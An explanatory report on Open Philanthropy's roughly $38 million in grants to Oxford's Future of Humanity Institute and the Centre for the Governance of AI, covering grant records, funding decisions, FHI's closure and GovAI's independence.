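# Open Philanthropy's funding of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI

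## The funder, the two institutes and the record of grants

Between 2016 and 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended about $38 million in grants for two related research groups in England. About $20.4 million was for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a University of Oxford institute that studied threats to humanity's survival. Another $16.8 million was for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside FHI and left the university in 2021. The remaining $0.7 million supported research led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder. FHI closed in 2024 with much of its largest grant unspent. GovAI kept growing and had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025.

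Open Philanthropy started as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, a foundation. According to GiveWell (2017), it became an independent organisation in June 2017, by which time it had recommended two grants to FHI. Its older pages use the name Open Philanthropy Project. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its communications director explained why in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025): the staff now worked with many donors, and "open" had partly referred to an early habit of publishing notes on almost every conversation with an expert, which they could not keep up as the organisation grew. According to its press release (Coefficient Giving, 2025), it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014, so the grants described here are less than 1 percent of the total.

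Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and it paid for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. For most of its history Open Philanthropy worked, in Coefficient Giving's words, as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Its employees studied an applicant and settled on a sum, and Good Ventures made the grant. This is why nearly every grant notice opens with the phrase "recommended a grant", which does not mean that a decision was still pending. Good Ventures' notice for a grant of March 2017, *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, uses "awarded" instead.

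FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy from 2005 to 2024, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed it. In 2017, Open Philanthropy described FHI's subject as the strategic analysis of existential risks, especially those that might come from advanced AI. Existential risks are events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. FHI also worked on biosecurity and on what it called macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect the very long-run future.

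GovAI studies AI governance, meaning the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. It also trains newcomers to the field. Its founding is usually dated to 2018, when it became a centre within FHI, although the director's note in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts it "ten years ago", presumably counting the research that came before the centre. After GovAI left Oxford in 2021, Effective Ventures, a charity that houses several projects, became its fiscal sponsor, so GovAI operated under the charity's legal status and final authority. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* policy from that period states that most of its funding so far had come from Open Philanthropy. GovAI's first full year as an independent organisation was 2025.

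### How Open Philanthropy settled the sums

Nick Beckstead, a programme officer, was Open Philanthropy's "grant investigator" for the early grants, the person who examined the applicant and made the case for a sum. He investigated FHI's general support in 2017 (money that an organisation may spend on any of its work), its large award in 2018, and a gift to Oxford that Open Philanthropy recommended for Dafoe's research. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019), published in August 2019, lists questions from the internal guidance for such officers. They concern the grant's place among other work in the field, the grantee's leadership, the size and duration of the grant, its cost-effectiveness, and the officer's own reservations and predictions. The list came out after Beckstead's grants, so it is only a rough guide to how he reasoned. The 2017 write-up does include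 details that can be checked, such as FHI's plan to use £1 million to raise its unrestricted reserves from about £327,000 to £1.327 million.

By September 2019 Open Philanthropy was trying a different method of deciding how much to give many of its largest grantees in effective altruism, a movement whose members look for ways to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the procedure. A small group of staff and trusted outside advisers read material from the organisations and met to discuss it, including how much more money each organisation could use well. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the grantees and could save part of it for later. Open Philanthropy set each grant at the average of the members' figures, rather than using a majority vote or consensus, because it wanted to leave room for individual judgment.

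Open Philanthropy said it needed the committee because its staff found it hard to judge the right size for each grant. They found it even harder to know each grantee well enough to hold it to account, given how much of its budget they were supplying. They also warned that other donors sometimes thought Open Philanthropy's investigations were deeper than they were, so a grant is weaker evidence of a grantee's quality than those donors might assume.

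The committee set four of the sums below, three for FHI and one for GovAI, worth about $6.1 million in total. Averaging judgments may well have made the figures less dependent on one officer's enthusiasms, but it left little explanation of them. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* gives a sum of $939,263 for the doctoral positions funded in 2020 and names the committee as investigator. Good Ventures adds only that Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups, and that the committee's aggregated judgments set the figure. Neither source explains why those judgments produced that amount. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and handed its work to two grantmaking teams. The notices for GovAI's later general support contain even less detail. They describe what GovAI does in a sentence or two and mention an earlier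 grant, but they don't name an investigator or give reasons for the funding.

### The known grants

Open Philanthropy's old database had eight entries for FHI and, in its last available version, ten for GovAI, the latest from February 2025. GovAI later received two more grants, $1 million in May 2025 and $2.8 million in June 2025. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records the June grant and mentions the May support. The Dafoe gifts are recorded under the names of two universities.

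Many database entries have no date, but the notices for later grants often supply one. Open Philanthropy's *GovAI General Support November 2024*, for example, mentions support in October 2024, which dates the $2.5 million grant to that month. Three other dates come from Longterm Wiki, a website that copies funders' grant data. Its *Centre for the Governance of AI — Compute Strategy Workshop* (2026) gives September 2022, and its entries for FHI's *Economist Survey* and *Administrative and Operational Support* give August and November 2021. Two grants have only approximate dates, inferred from their place in lists that run from newest to oldest.

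| For | Date | Amount | Purpose | Route |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| FHI | September 2016 | $115,652 | Hiring Piers Millett to work on biosecurity | To FHI, as an advance part of the 2017 grant |
| FHI | March 2017 | $1,995,425 | General support | To FHI; Beckstead |
| FHI | July 2018 | $12,250,810 | AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy | To FHI, partly conditional on hiring; Beckstead |
| FHI | February 2020 | $939,263 | New doctoral positions | To FHI; committee |
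| FHI | May 2020 | $1,586,224 | Research Scholars Programme (two grants) | To FHI; committee |
| FHI | 2021, by August | $3,121,861 | Research Scholars Programme | To FHI; committee |
| FHI | August 2021 | $30,000 | Survey of economists about future growth | To FHI |
| FHI | November 2021 | $400,000 | Administration and operations | Through Effective Ventures Foundation UK |
| FHI, total | | $20,439,235 | | |
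| Dafoe | 2017 | $299,320 | Research on the global politics of AI (two gifts) | To Yale University |
| Dafoe | After the Yale gifts | $429,770 | The same research | To the University of Oxford; Beckstead |
| Dafoe, total | | $729,090 | | |
| GovAI | 2020 | $450,000 | General support, intended for three visiting researchers | Through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative; committee |
| GovAI | December 2021 | $2,537,600 | Field-building | Listed under GovAI |
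| GovAI | September 2022 | $50,532 | Workshop on computing power and AI | Listed under GovAI |
| GovAI | Between September 2022 and May 2023 | $19,200 | Research assistant | Listed under GovAI |
| GovAI | May 2023 | $3,000,000 | General support | Listed under GovAI |
| GovAI | October 2024 | $2,500,000 | General support | Listed under GovAI |
| GovAI | November 2024 | $600,000 | General support | Listed under GovAI |
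| GovAI | November 2024 | $400,000 | General support over two years | Listed under GovAI |
| GovAI | February 2025 | $441,613 | Field-building | Listed under GovAI |
| GovAI | February 2025 | $2,995,207 | General support (two grants) | Listed under GovAI |
| GovAI | May 2025 | $1,000,000 | Support for GovAI | Listed under GovAI |
| GovAI | June 2025 | $2,800,000 | General support | Listed under GovAI |
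| GovAI, total | | $16,794,152 | | |
| All grants | | $37,962,477 | | |

In the table, "field-building" means work that increases the number and skill of people in a field, such as fellowships and conferences. A single 2018 grant makes up 60 percent of FHI's total. GovAI received a larger number of smaller grants, and about three quarters of the money was general support.

### Reading the record

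The table uses the latest published amounts, some of which differ from those Open Philanthropy first announced. For example, Open Philanthropy listed GovAI's 2023 general support grant at $1.5 million in a notice last revised in March 2024. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)*, revised in July 2024, lists the same grant at $3 million. So the funder doubled the grant in mid-2024 without creating a new entry, and totals by award date will put $1.5 million in the wrong year. Neither notice shows the figure from before March 2024. Open Philanthropy changed FHI's 2018 award five times between November 2018 and January 2021, but the copy on Good Ventures' site includes only the first three changes. When two copies of a notice disagree, the one with the later revision date is safer to use. Adding the two funders' lists together would count the same grants twice.

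A search by recipient also misses some of the funding. Before GovAI had its own entry, Dafoe's governance research drew on gifts to Yale, a gift to Oxford, FHI's general support and part of FHI's 2018 award. Open Philanthropy meant the Yale gifts to cover salary and relocation costs for Dafoe's work at FHI, but they do not appear among FHI's eight entries. GovAI's $16.8 million therefore leaves out much of what the funder spent on building up the team, and FHI's $20.4 million includes some of it. Some grants also went through intermediaries, which are charities that receive a grant on behalf of another group. Open Philanthropy sent GovAI's 2020 grant through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and FHI's 2021 administrative grant through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, but the database names the research group in both cases rather than the charity that received the payment.

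The subject labels can mislead even more. Open Philanthropy filed every GovAI entry in its database under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". It spread FHI's eight grants over four headings, and only the 2017 general support grant has the AI label. Someone who filtered the database for AI would therefore find about $2 million for FHI, a tenth of the total. They would miss the 2018 award, even though Open Philanthropy said that one of its largest purposes was to keep and attract staff for FHI's AI governance programme.

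Exchange rates cause a smaller distortion. Several grants were in pounds, and Open Philanthropy converted each at the rate of the day. The rate was about $1.30 to the pound for the first grant in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017), and about $1.22 for the two scholars' grants of May 2020, which it put at £1,298,023. FHI paid its staff in pounds, so the dollar totals are a slightly inconsistent measure of what it could buy.

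All these figures are sums that the funder promised, and the database does not record what the recipients spent. For FHI the difference between the two is large. The 2018 award was last revised three years before the institute closed, so the figure of $12,250,810 cannot reflect the money left over at the end. For GovAI the problem is mostly timing. Its known grants from 2025 total $7.2 million, or 61 percent of the $11.9 million it spent that year, but this percentage does not show how much of the year's work Open Philanthropy paid for. A grant may cover several years, as the $400,000 from November 2024 did, and some of the 2025 spending may have come from earlier awards.

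The record has also become harder to consult. Coefficient Giving replaced its central database with a selection of featured grants for each fund when it changed its name. The remaining sources are saved pages, Good Ventures' list and aggregators, which require care because they mix donors. For instance, Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI* describes a grant of about $17,000 from January 2021. The table omits this grant because it appears to come from another funder, which has 466 grants on the site compared with Coefficient Giving's 2,625.

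No grant to GovAI after June 2025 is known, but this is weak evidence that the funding stopped. GovAI thanked Open Philanthropy, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, for commitments and donations during 2025, but gave no amounts. Other grantees have continued to receive money. The research nonprofit Epoch AI lists its larger donations on its *Support Us* page, including three from Coefficient Giving in 2026, one of them for $22.7 million in October. The GovAI total is best treated as a minimum.

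## Funding the Future of Humanity Institute inside Oxford University

### Early funding

FHI began in 2005 as a three-year project. Its first money was a small part of a gift of more than £70 million to Oxford from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025). Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). The report attributes 60 percent of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 to the Oxford Martin School (the interdisciplinary school that Martin endowed), 20 percent to the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 percent to private donors. The sums it lists total about £4.4 million, or roughly £400,000 a year. In the early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom.

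That breakdown appears to leave out project grants from academic funders, which strongly influenced what FHI studied. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. The staff tried to produce what the EU required while protecting time for the questions they cared about. In a comment from those years, quoted by Sandberg, FHI complained that for lack of private money "we have to chase academic funding pots", that this led to less relevant work, and that potential donors might then see that work as a reason not to give.

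Amlin also funded a specific subject, paying FHI £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 to study whether insurers that rely on the same few catastrophe models might all fail together. Sandberg considers the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later passed it to others.

### The 2017 case for general support

By early 2017 FHI was spending about £1 million a year, and most of its income came from academic grants, which were irregular and hard to predict. Its unrestricted reserves of £327,000 would have lasted about four months. Open Philanthropy argued in *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), its write-up of the March 2017 grant, that larger reserves would help FHI plan. FHI would put £1 million of the £1,620,452 grant into reserves and spend the rest on new junior staff. With enough in reserve to cover a little over a year's spending, it could offer someone a job without waiting for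 the result of a grant application, or keep a researcher on between grants.

Nick Beckstead's case for the grant relied heavily on Bostrom. Beckstead considered *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about AI that surpasses human abilities, the best strategic analysis so far of the risks from advanced AI. He saw the chance of more work from Bostrom as a key benefit. He was also impressed by the breadth of FHI's researchers and their sympathy with effective altruism. FHI was collaborating on technical safety work with Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, and Piers Millett's arrival filled a gap in biosecurity. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on AI strategy.

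The write-up also lists four reservations:

- Junior researchers worked without much attention from a senior investigator, and might have chosen better projects or carried them out better with more guidance.
- Much of FHI's most influential work came from Bostrom. His own work already had funding and he gave junior staff little guidance, so additional money might bring sharply diminishing returns.
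- FHI had little experience of policy analysis and advocacy.
- Its command of machine learning and biotechnology was "somewhat limited", which could hurt its credibility or cause it to miss important points. Open Philanthropy expected recent and forthcoming hires to help.

The second reservation is hard to reconcile with Beckstead's hope of more work from Bostrom. If Bostrom already had funding, a grant could help him only indirectly, perhaps by sparing him some fundraising. Open Philanthropy did not explain how it expected this to happen.

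Open Philanthropy planned to follow up by asking whom FHI had hired and what those hires had produced, what its most important research had been, whether the reserves had been useful, how its collaborations with AI companies were going, whether it had won other grants, and what Millett had done. The notice for the much larger award sixteen months later contains no answers to these questions.

### The 2018 award and its hiring condition

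In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a series of awards to FHI over three years. The last version of Open Philanthropy's notice, *Future of Humanity Institute*, gives the maximum total as £13,428,434. Oxford University's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* called the award the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, with £6 million committed up front and the rest contingent on hiring. The Oxford Martin School's version, *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), published that October, describes the later money as "earmarked for the recruitment of staff".

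The largest parts of the award funded a training programme led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, which became the Research Scholars Programme, and the hiring and retention of staff in biosecurity and AI governance. It also covered up to eight graduate scholarships.

Open Philanthropy did not say why it made over half the award conditional, but the likely reasons are fairly clear. Salaries are the main cost of an institute like FHI, and money for an unfilled post goes unused until someone is hired. By paying as FHI hired, Open Philanthropy could keep the balance available for other uses and limit its losses if the expansion failed. Recruitment was also uncertain. Sandberg recalls that applicants for FHI jobs often seemed too narrow in their interests. The condition also suited the 2017 worry about diminishing returns, since FHI would have to find suitable people before it received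 the money for them.

FHI could not hire anyone by itself. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, so its staff were university employees and every appointment had to go through university procedures. Some appointment panels included faculty members from outside FHI. According to Sandberg, it was nearly impossible to arrange senior hires from disciplines that belonged to other faculties, a serious handicap for an institute that wanted computer scientists and biologists. The university also made it very hard to hire people without a conventional academic background. The award therefore depended on the faculty's consent. If the faculty stopped appointing people, FHI could neither earn the conditional money nor spend much of what it already had.

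Revisions to the notice give a rough idea of how much Open Philanthropy released. Good Ventures listed about $12.07 million as committed in September 2019, and the final figure, from January 2021, was only $184,000 higher. The final figure was about £9.4 million at roughly $1.30 to the pound, or 70 percent of the ceiling. Most of the conditional money FHI obtained therefore came within about a year of the announcement. The remaining £4 million or so was still uncommitted when Open Philanthropy last updated the notice.

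### From the hiring freeze to the closure

Just before the pandemic FHI had about 40 staff, and the faculty had limited administrative capacity to hire more. Sandberg says one of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was the number needed to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Several FHI staff told Ough, a journalist, that relations worsened after a new faculty chair took over in 2018. The chair declined to comment. At a 2019 brainstorming session on what might destroy the institute, many staff suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze.

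In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute wrote that the faculty had stopped it from hiring or raising funds from 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and adds that it was occasionally eased for short periods after negotiation. The fundraising ban was not complete either, because Open Philanthropy still sent a $3.1 million grant for early-career researchers through the university in 2021.

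FHI's short contracts made the hiring freeze much more damaging. The institute usually hired people for two or three years because, in Sandberg's view, it was practically impossible to dismiss anyone at the university. He estimates that about 30 percent of recruits received an offer to stay on, so FHI had to hire constantly to stay the same size. At that rate, with no new appointments, a staff of 40 would shrink to about 12 after one round of contracts. In a personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg writes that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen to its 2017 level, partly because GovAI had left in 2021.

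The freeze also kept FHI from spending much of its largest grant. Sandberg says "a large part" of the 2018 award remained unspent, which he blames on the faculty's limited capacity for hiring and the freezes that followed, but he doesn't give a figure. Because he gives the award's size as £13.3 million, its maximum, the unspent part may include the roughly £4 million that Open Philanthropy had not committed, so Oxford may not have held all of it.

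FHI asked Open Philanthropy to make the case to the vice-chancellor, who runs the university, for giving FHI more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that this "did not go down well with Oxford". Ough gives no date for the request but describes it before the events of August 2021. That month Cotton-Barratt, who led one of the main programmes in the 2018 award, resigned. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom thought this set FHI back administratively by about a year.

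Open Philanthropy also began to pay for some of FHI's needs outside the university. In November 2021 it gave $400,000 for administration and operations through the charity Effective Ventures Foundation UK. A year later, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation*, the same charity received £1.5 million ($1,835,390) for an Oxford office that FHI shared with several other organisations. Open Philanthropy listed this grant under the charity's name, so FHI's total does not include it. These payments could provide desks and some administrative help, but not university posts. When Tanya Singh, a senior operations manager who sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022, the faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours.

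Looking for a way out, senior staff considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, leaving the university altogether, or hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford affiliation. The move to Physics got as far as discussions, and FHI staff suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging it. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a 2024 article by Ough, quotes Bostrom as wishing he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

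In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had called Black people less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it found his apology sincere, and he returned to work. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

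### Competing explanations

FHI says the faculty's bureaucracy slowly suffocated it. Oxford has said very little. In a statement to Ough, the university said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. When he asked whether the email had played a part, the university said it had not.

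The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, which supports that answer, at least for the origin of the dispute. A commenter in the forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday*, who had contributed to an earlier review of FHI's place in the university, described the relationship as "already highly dysfunctional" by then. The scandal may still have cost FHI allies when it badly needed them.

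Some former staff put much of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its administrator in the early 2010s, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Most of Ough's examples are minor. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments, and FHI once forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, saw a deeper difference in values, with the faculty caring about well-cited papers in prestigious journals and FHI about "cool ideas that could improve the world".

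Sandberg accepts part of this criticism in a section of his report called "Where we failed". He writes that FHI did not put enough effort into university politics to form a stable relationship with the faculty. It made "serious missteps" in its messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take them. It also kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. These admissions are somewhat more credible because he was generally loyal to FHI and also blames the faculty.

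The Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, worked on similarly broad questions and was still running when FHI closed, though it has since shut down too. Ough calls it less zany and "more academically legible". Its survival past FHI's closure suggests that the faculty could tolerate an institute of this general kind, and that FHI's size and conduct mattered. But nearly all the evidence comes from people who worked at FHI, and the faculty has never publicly given its reasons for the freeze.

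The two sides' accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Ough reports that FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole". If the university lacked the capacity to manage FHI, the 2018 award probably made the problem worse. It paid for rapid growth in the number of researchers, but its published terms do not mention money for the faculty staff who would have to process the appointments.

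### The 2017 reservations in hindsight

Open Philanthropy's most accurate reservation was about Bostrom. It worried that FHI's best research depended too much on him, but the greater danger, which it did not mention, was that FHI's relationship with Oxford also depended too much on him. Ough was told that while Bostrom was suspended, the university refused to discuss FHI's future with his staff because it considered this a matter for the director. The worry about research looks too pessimistic. The AI governance programme under Allan Dafoe became FHI's largest team, so the institute could grow around someone other than Bostrom.

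Open Philanthropy was partly right about the lack of guidance for junior researchers. Cotton-Barratt's complaints about delegation and communication point to the same weakness in management, although they are more about how the institute was run than how research was supervised. The programme he led was partly a remedy, and its inclusion in the 2018 award suggests that Open Philanthropy agreed.

The other two reservations, about FHI's inexperience in policy and in technical subjects, turned out to matter less. By the early 2020s FHI staff had spoken to the British parliament, co-written a report on the country's resilience to extreme risks and taken secondments in government. They were also publishing at AI conferences, and a forecasting project set up by FHI researchers advised several governments during the pandemic. None of this proves that the work was good, but inexperience in these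 areas did not cause FHI's closure.

The write-up did not mention the most important risk, that Oxford might stop FHI from using the money. None of the six follow-up questions mentions the faculty. There had been some warning signs. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism concerns a period before the grant, and Open Philanthropy might have learned of the problem by talking to him or another former administrator. It may have discussed the risk privately, since FHI staff reviewed the write-up before publication and a funder might hesitate to criticise a grantee's host in public. Still, the next award made FHI more dependent on the faculty's cooperation.

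Sandberg's lesson for funders is that long-term funding with fewer restrictions on topic is worth more than "big funding". FHI's early years support the case for fewer restrictions, since a shortage of flexible money pushed it into work it considered less important. Its later years support the point about size, since a record donation was of limited use when FHI could not hire. But Sandberg also describes Open Philanthropy's money as "generous and unrestricted", and that did not protect FHI from the freeze. The reserves from 2017 were meant to let FHI make job offers with confidence, but they lost much of their purpose once it needed special permission to make any.

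When a funder supports an institute inside a university, its agreement with the university may matter as much as its agreement with the institute. Before the 2018 award, Open Philanthropy could have asked the faculty to approve a set number of posts, offered to pay for administrators to handle the hiring, and arranged for unspent money to follow the staff if they left Oxford.

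## Funding the Centre for the Governance of AI before and after it left Oxford

### Grants that followed Allan Dafoe

GovAI grew out of a small group at Yale University, where Allan Dafoe taught political science. The group, called the Global Politics of AI Research Group, started in 2016, according to GovAI. The Governance of AI Program succeeded it at Oxford in 2017, and GovAI replaced that program a year later.

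Open Philanthropy supported Dafoe's own research with gifts to Yale and, after he moved, to Oxford, totalling about $729,000. Its grants to FHI paid for other members of the team, but the published totals do not show how much of that money went to AI governance.

The first grant in GovAI's own name came in May 2020, while it was still part of the university. The $450,000 was nominally general support, though GovAI planned to spend it on visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. Open Philanthropy sent it through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that hires people and buys things for university research groups. Open Philanthropy did not explain why, but the likely reason is that a small charity can pay a visitor without going through a university's approvals, which FHI's staff already found slow. Oxford's hiring freeze cannot be the reason,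 because it began several months later.

### Why GovAI left

In 2021 GovAI announced on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, that it was leaving Oxford. DeepMind had a senior role for Dafoe, and Oxford said that he could not hold posts at both and that GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his appointment. The staff decided to set up an independent nonprofit. They had already considered this, partly because administrative overhead would be much lower, and most of GovAI's members worked outside Oxford anyway.

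Anders Sandberg, in his final report on FHI, gives a simpler reason: GovAI left to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. The DeepMind role explains the timing, and the restrictions help to explain why Dafoe's colleagues left too, instead of looking for another Oxford academic to lead the centre. In a review of its first months outside the university, GovAI said it had gained flexibility in hiring and fundraising, which the faculty had been restricting, and in operations and programme development. GovAI also had a reason to be tactful in its announcement, because several people who planned to join the new organisation still worked at FHI and needed the university's approval.

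The accounts differ more on what would have happened if DeepMind had not wanted Dafoe. Sandberg's account suggests that GovAI would have left Oxford sooner or later. GovAI's own account leaves open the possibility that it would have stayed, perhaps with a separate nonprofit alongside it.

GovAI's place at Oxford depended on one person's job, much as FHI's depended on Bostrom. The 2018 award had paid to hire and keep AI governance staff at FHI, but within three years the team's founder and several of its researchers were leaving. Open Philanthropy still benefited from that spending because they continued the same work elsewhere, and it was willing to fund them there.

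### The new organisation

GovAI relaunched in October 2021 with Ben Garfinkel as acting director and Dafoe as president, an advisory role. Garfinkel had been a founding member of the Yale group. The break with FHI was gradual. GovAI stayed in the same building, and Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI governance team. FHI's grants may therefore have continued to pay for part of GovAI's leadership for a while. The five members of the new advisory board were Dafoe, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, Ajeya Cotra, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

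At this stage GovAI had no charity of its own, so Open Philanthropy's two-year grant of $2,537,600 in December 2021 went through its fiscal sponsor, the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose parent charity later took the name Effective Ventures. The Berkeley charity had been a way around Oxford's procedures, but here GovAI could not have accepted the money without an intermediary. Open Philanthropy said the grant was for building the field of AI governance research, including GovAI's own research and training for newcomers.

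Under the arrangement, GovAI moved from one host to another. The advisory board's recommendations were not yet binding, but GovAI said in its conflict-of-interest policy that it was committed to following them. It also said that it operated separately from the sponsor's other projects.

GovAI completed its separation from Effective Ventures in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). It now consists of an American charity and a British subsidiary, and its advisory board has become a formal board of directors. Dafoe and Cotra left at that point. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology and the balance of power, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator, joined soon afterwards.

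It is hard to tell whether GovAI got the lower overhead it had hoped for. According to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024), GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023, including $1.1 million on overheads, but there is no comparable figure for its years at Oxford. Independence also brought administrative work, and GovAI more than doubled its operations team in 2024, partly to take over tasks that Effective Ventures had handled.

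In April 2025 GovAI moved its main office from Oxford to King's Cross in London, to be closer to policymakers and to a larger pool of potential staff. With the move, its spending on facilities and equipment rose from roughly $0.6 million in 2024, about 10 percent of total spending, to roughly $2.4 million in 2025, about 20 percent of a total that had nearly doubled. Some of the 2025 spending was a one-off expense for fitting out the office. GovAI has since planned another office in Washington, DC.

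### From project money to general support

Open Philanthropy's early grants to GovAI were mostly for specific purposes, such as the visitors in 2020, field-building in 2021, and later a workshop and a research assistant. From May 2023 nearly all of the money was general support. This change was smaller than it appears. In its notices for the 2021 field-building grant and the June 2025 general support grant, Open Philanthropy used the same sentence to say that GovAI would conduct research and "develop a talent pipeline for those interested in entering the field". Still, general support gave GovAI more freedom to pay for things that are hard to fit into a project, such as a London office.

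The pace of the grants also increased. Between October 2024 and June 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended eight grants to GovAI worth $10.7 million in total, nearly two thirds of all the money in its known grants that name GovAI.

Relying on separate grants can make planning difficult, because an organisation that signs a lease or offers someone a permanent job needs to know whether its income will last as long as those commitments. Two of the eight grants have a known duration, and they are among the smallest. One was $400,000 over two years, and the other, according to Open Philanthropy, was $600,000 over three. Each comes to $200,000 a year, enough for one or two salaries. The notices for the largest grants, including $2.5 million in October 2024 and $2.8 million in June 2025, give no duration.

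GovAI may have had more certainty about its funding than this list suggests. In the spring of 2024 it said it was "poised to secure" a commitment from Open Philanthropy that would cover most of its expenses for two years, with room for growth. Some or all of the later grants could be instalments of that commitment. The money might also have been split because, under GovAI's new legal structure, the American and British organisations each needed their own grant. If so, GovAI could plan around the total, whatever the number of grants.

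If the grants were separate decisions, that mainly benefited Open Philanthropy, which could watch GovAI hire before deciding whether to pay for more. Part of FHI's 2018 award was conditional for the same reason. GovAI would have carried more of the risk, since it had to expand before knowing whether the next grant would come.

### How much GovAI depends on Open Philanthropy

Filed accounts provide limited information about GovAI's funding. GovAI had no British company until 7 August 2024, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for CENTRE FOR THE GOVERNANCE OF AI (15883729)*. The company's first accounts were not due until May 2026, and they cover only the British subsidiary. The American parent must file a tax return, but US law does not require charities like GovAI to publish their donors' names.

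GovAI has said that it raised $3.8 million in 2021 to support its work over the coming years. If that figure includes Open Philanthropy's two-year grant from December, Open Philanthropy supplied about two thirds of it. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, by July 2022 Open Philanthropy had provided almost $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. Open Philanthropy gave about 80 percent of the combined total from these three, but its share of all GovAI's funding was lower, because the total leaves out the Center for Emerging Risk Research and at least one anonymous donor.

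Open Philanthropy's known grants to GovAI from December 2021 to June 2025 total $16.3 million. GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023, $6.1 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025, a total of $21.9 million without counting 2022. Even if GovAI had spent all of those grants by the end of 2025, they would have covered no more than three quarters of its spending. GovAI has also said that most of its funding up to the Effective Ventures period came from Open Philanthropy, and it expected the same for the two years after that. Open Philanthropy's share in later years therefore seems likely to have been between half and three quarters, unless it made large grants in late 2025 that have not come to light.

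The other funders have varied. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, supported GovAI in 2021 and 2025. The Waking Up Foundation gave in 2023 and 2024, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, gave in 2024 and 2025. Small donors gave just over $100,000 in total in 2023.

Some of these funding sources were connected. Effective Altruism Funds was a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, so for a time one of GovAI's donors and its fiscal sponsor belonged to the same charity. Most of the other donors also had close links to effective altruism, so a loss of confidence in GovAI within the movement, or a fall in the movement's wealth, could have affected several donors at once.

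GovAI acknowledged the problem in its report on 2023, saying that it wanted a wider range of supporters and expected to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024. A year later it was still relying on a "relatively small number of donors" and expected to hire the fundraiser in 2025. Open Philanthropy's generosity may have made finding other donors less urgent. For an organisation growing this fast, it is much easier to get another grant from a funder that knows it well than several from new ones.

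### The DeepMind conflict of interest

GovAI announced in 2021 that Dafoe would stay on as a co-leader. One commenter objected that this created a "severe conflict of interest". DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and regulation of AI companies could affect Alphabet's share price. GovAI's research agenda included questions about how states could gain control over such companies. The commenter worried about anything GovAI did on the subject and anything it avoided doing. He later withdrew a claim that Alphabet was obliged to maximise its share price, but said this did not change his main point.

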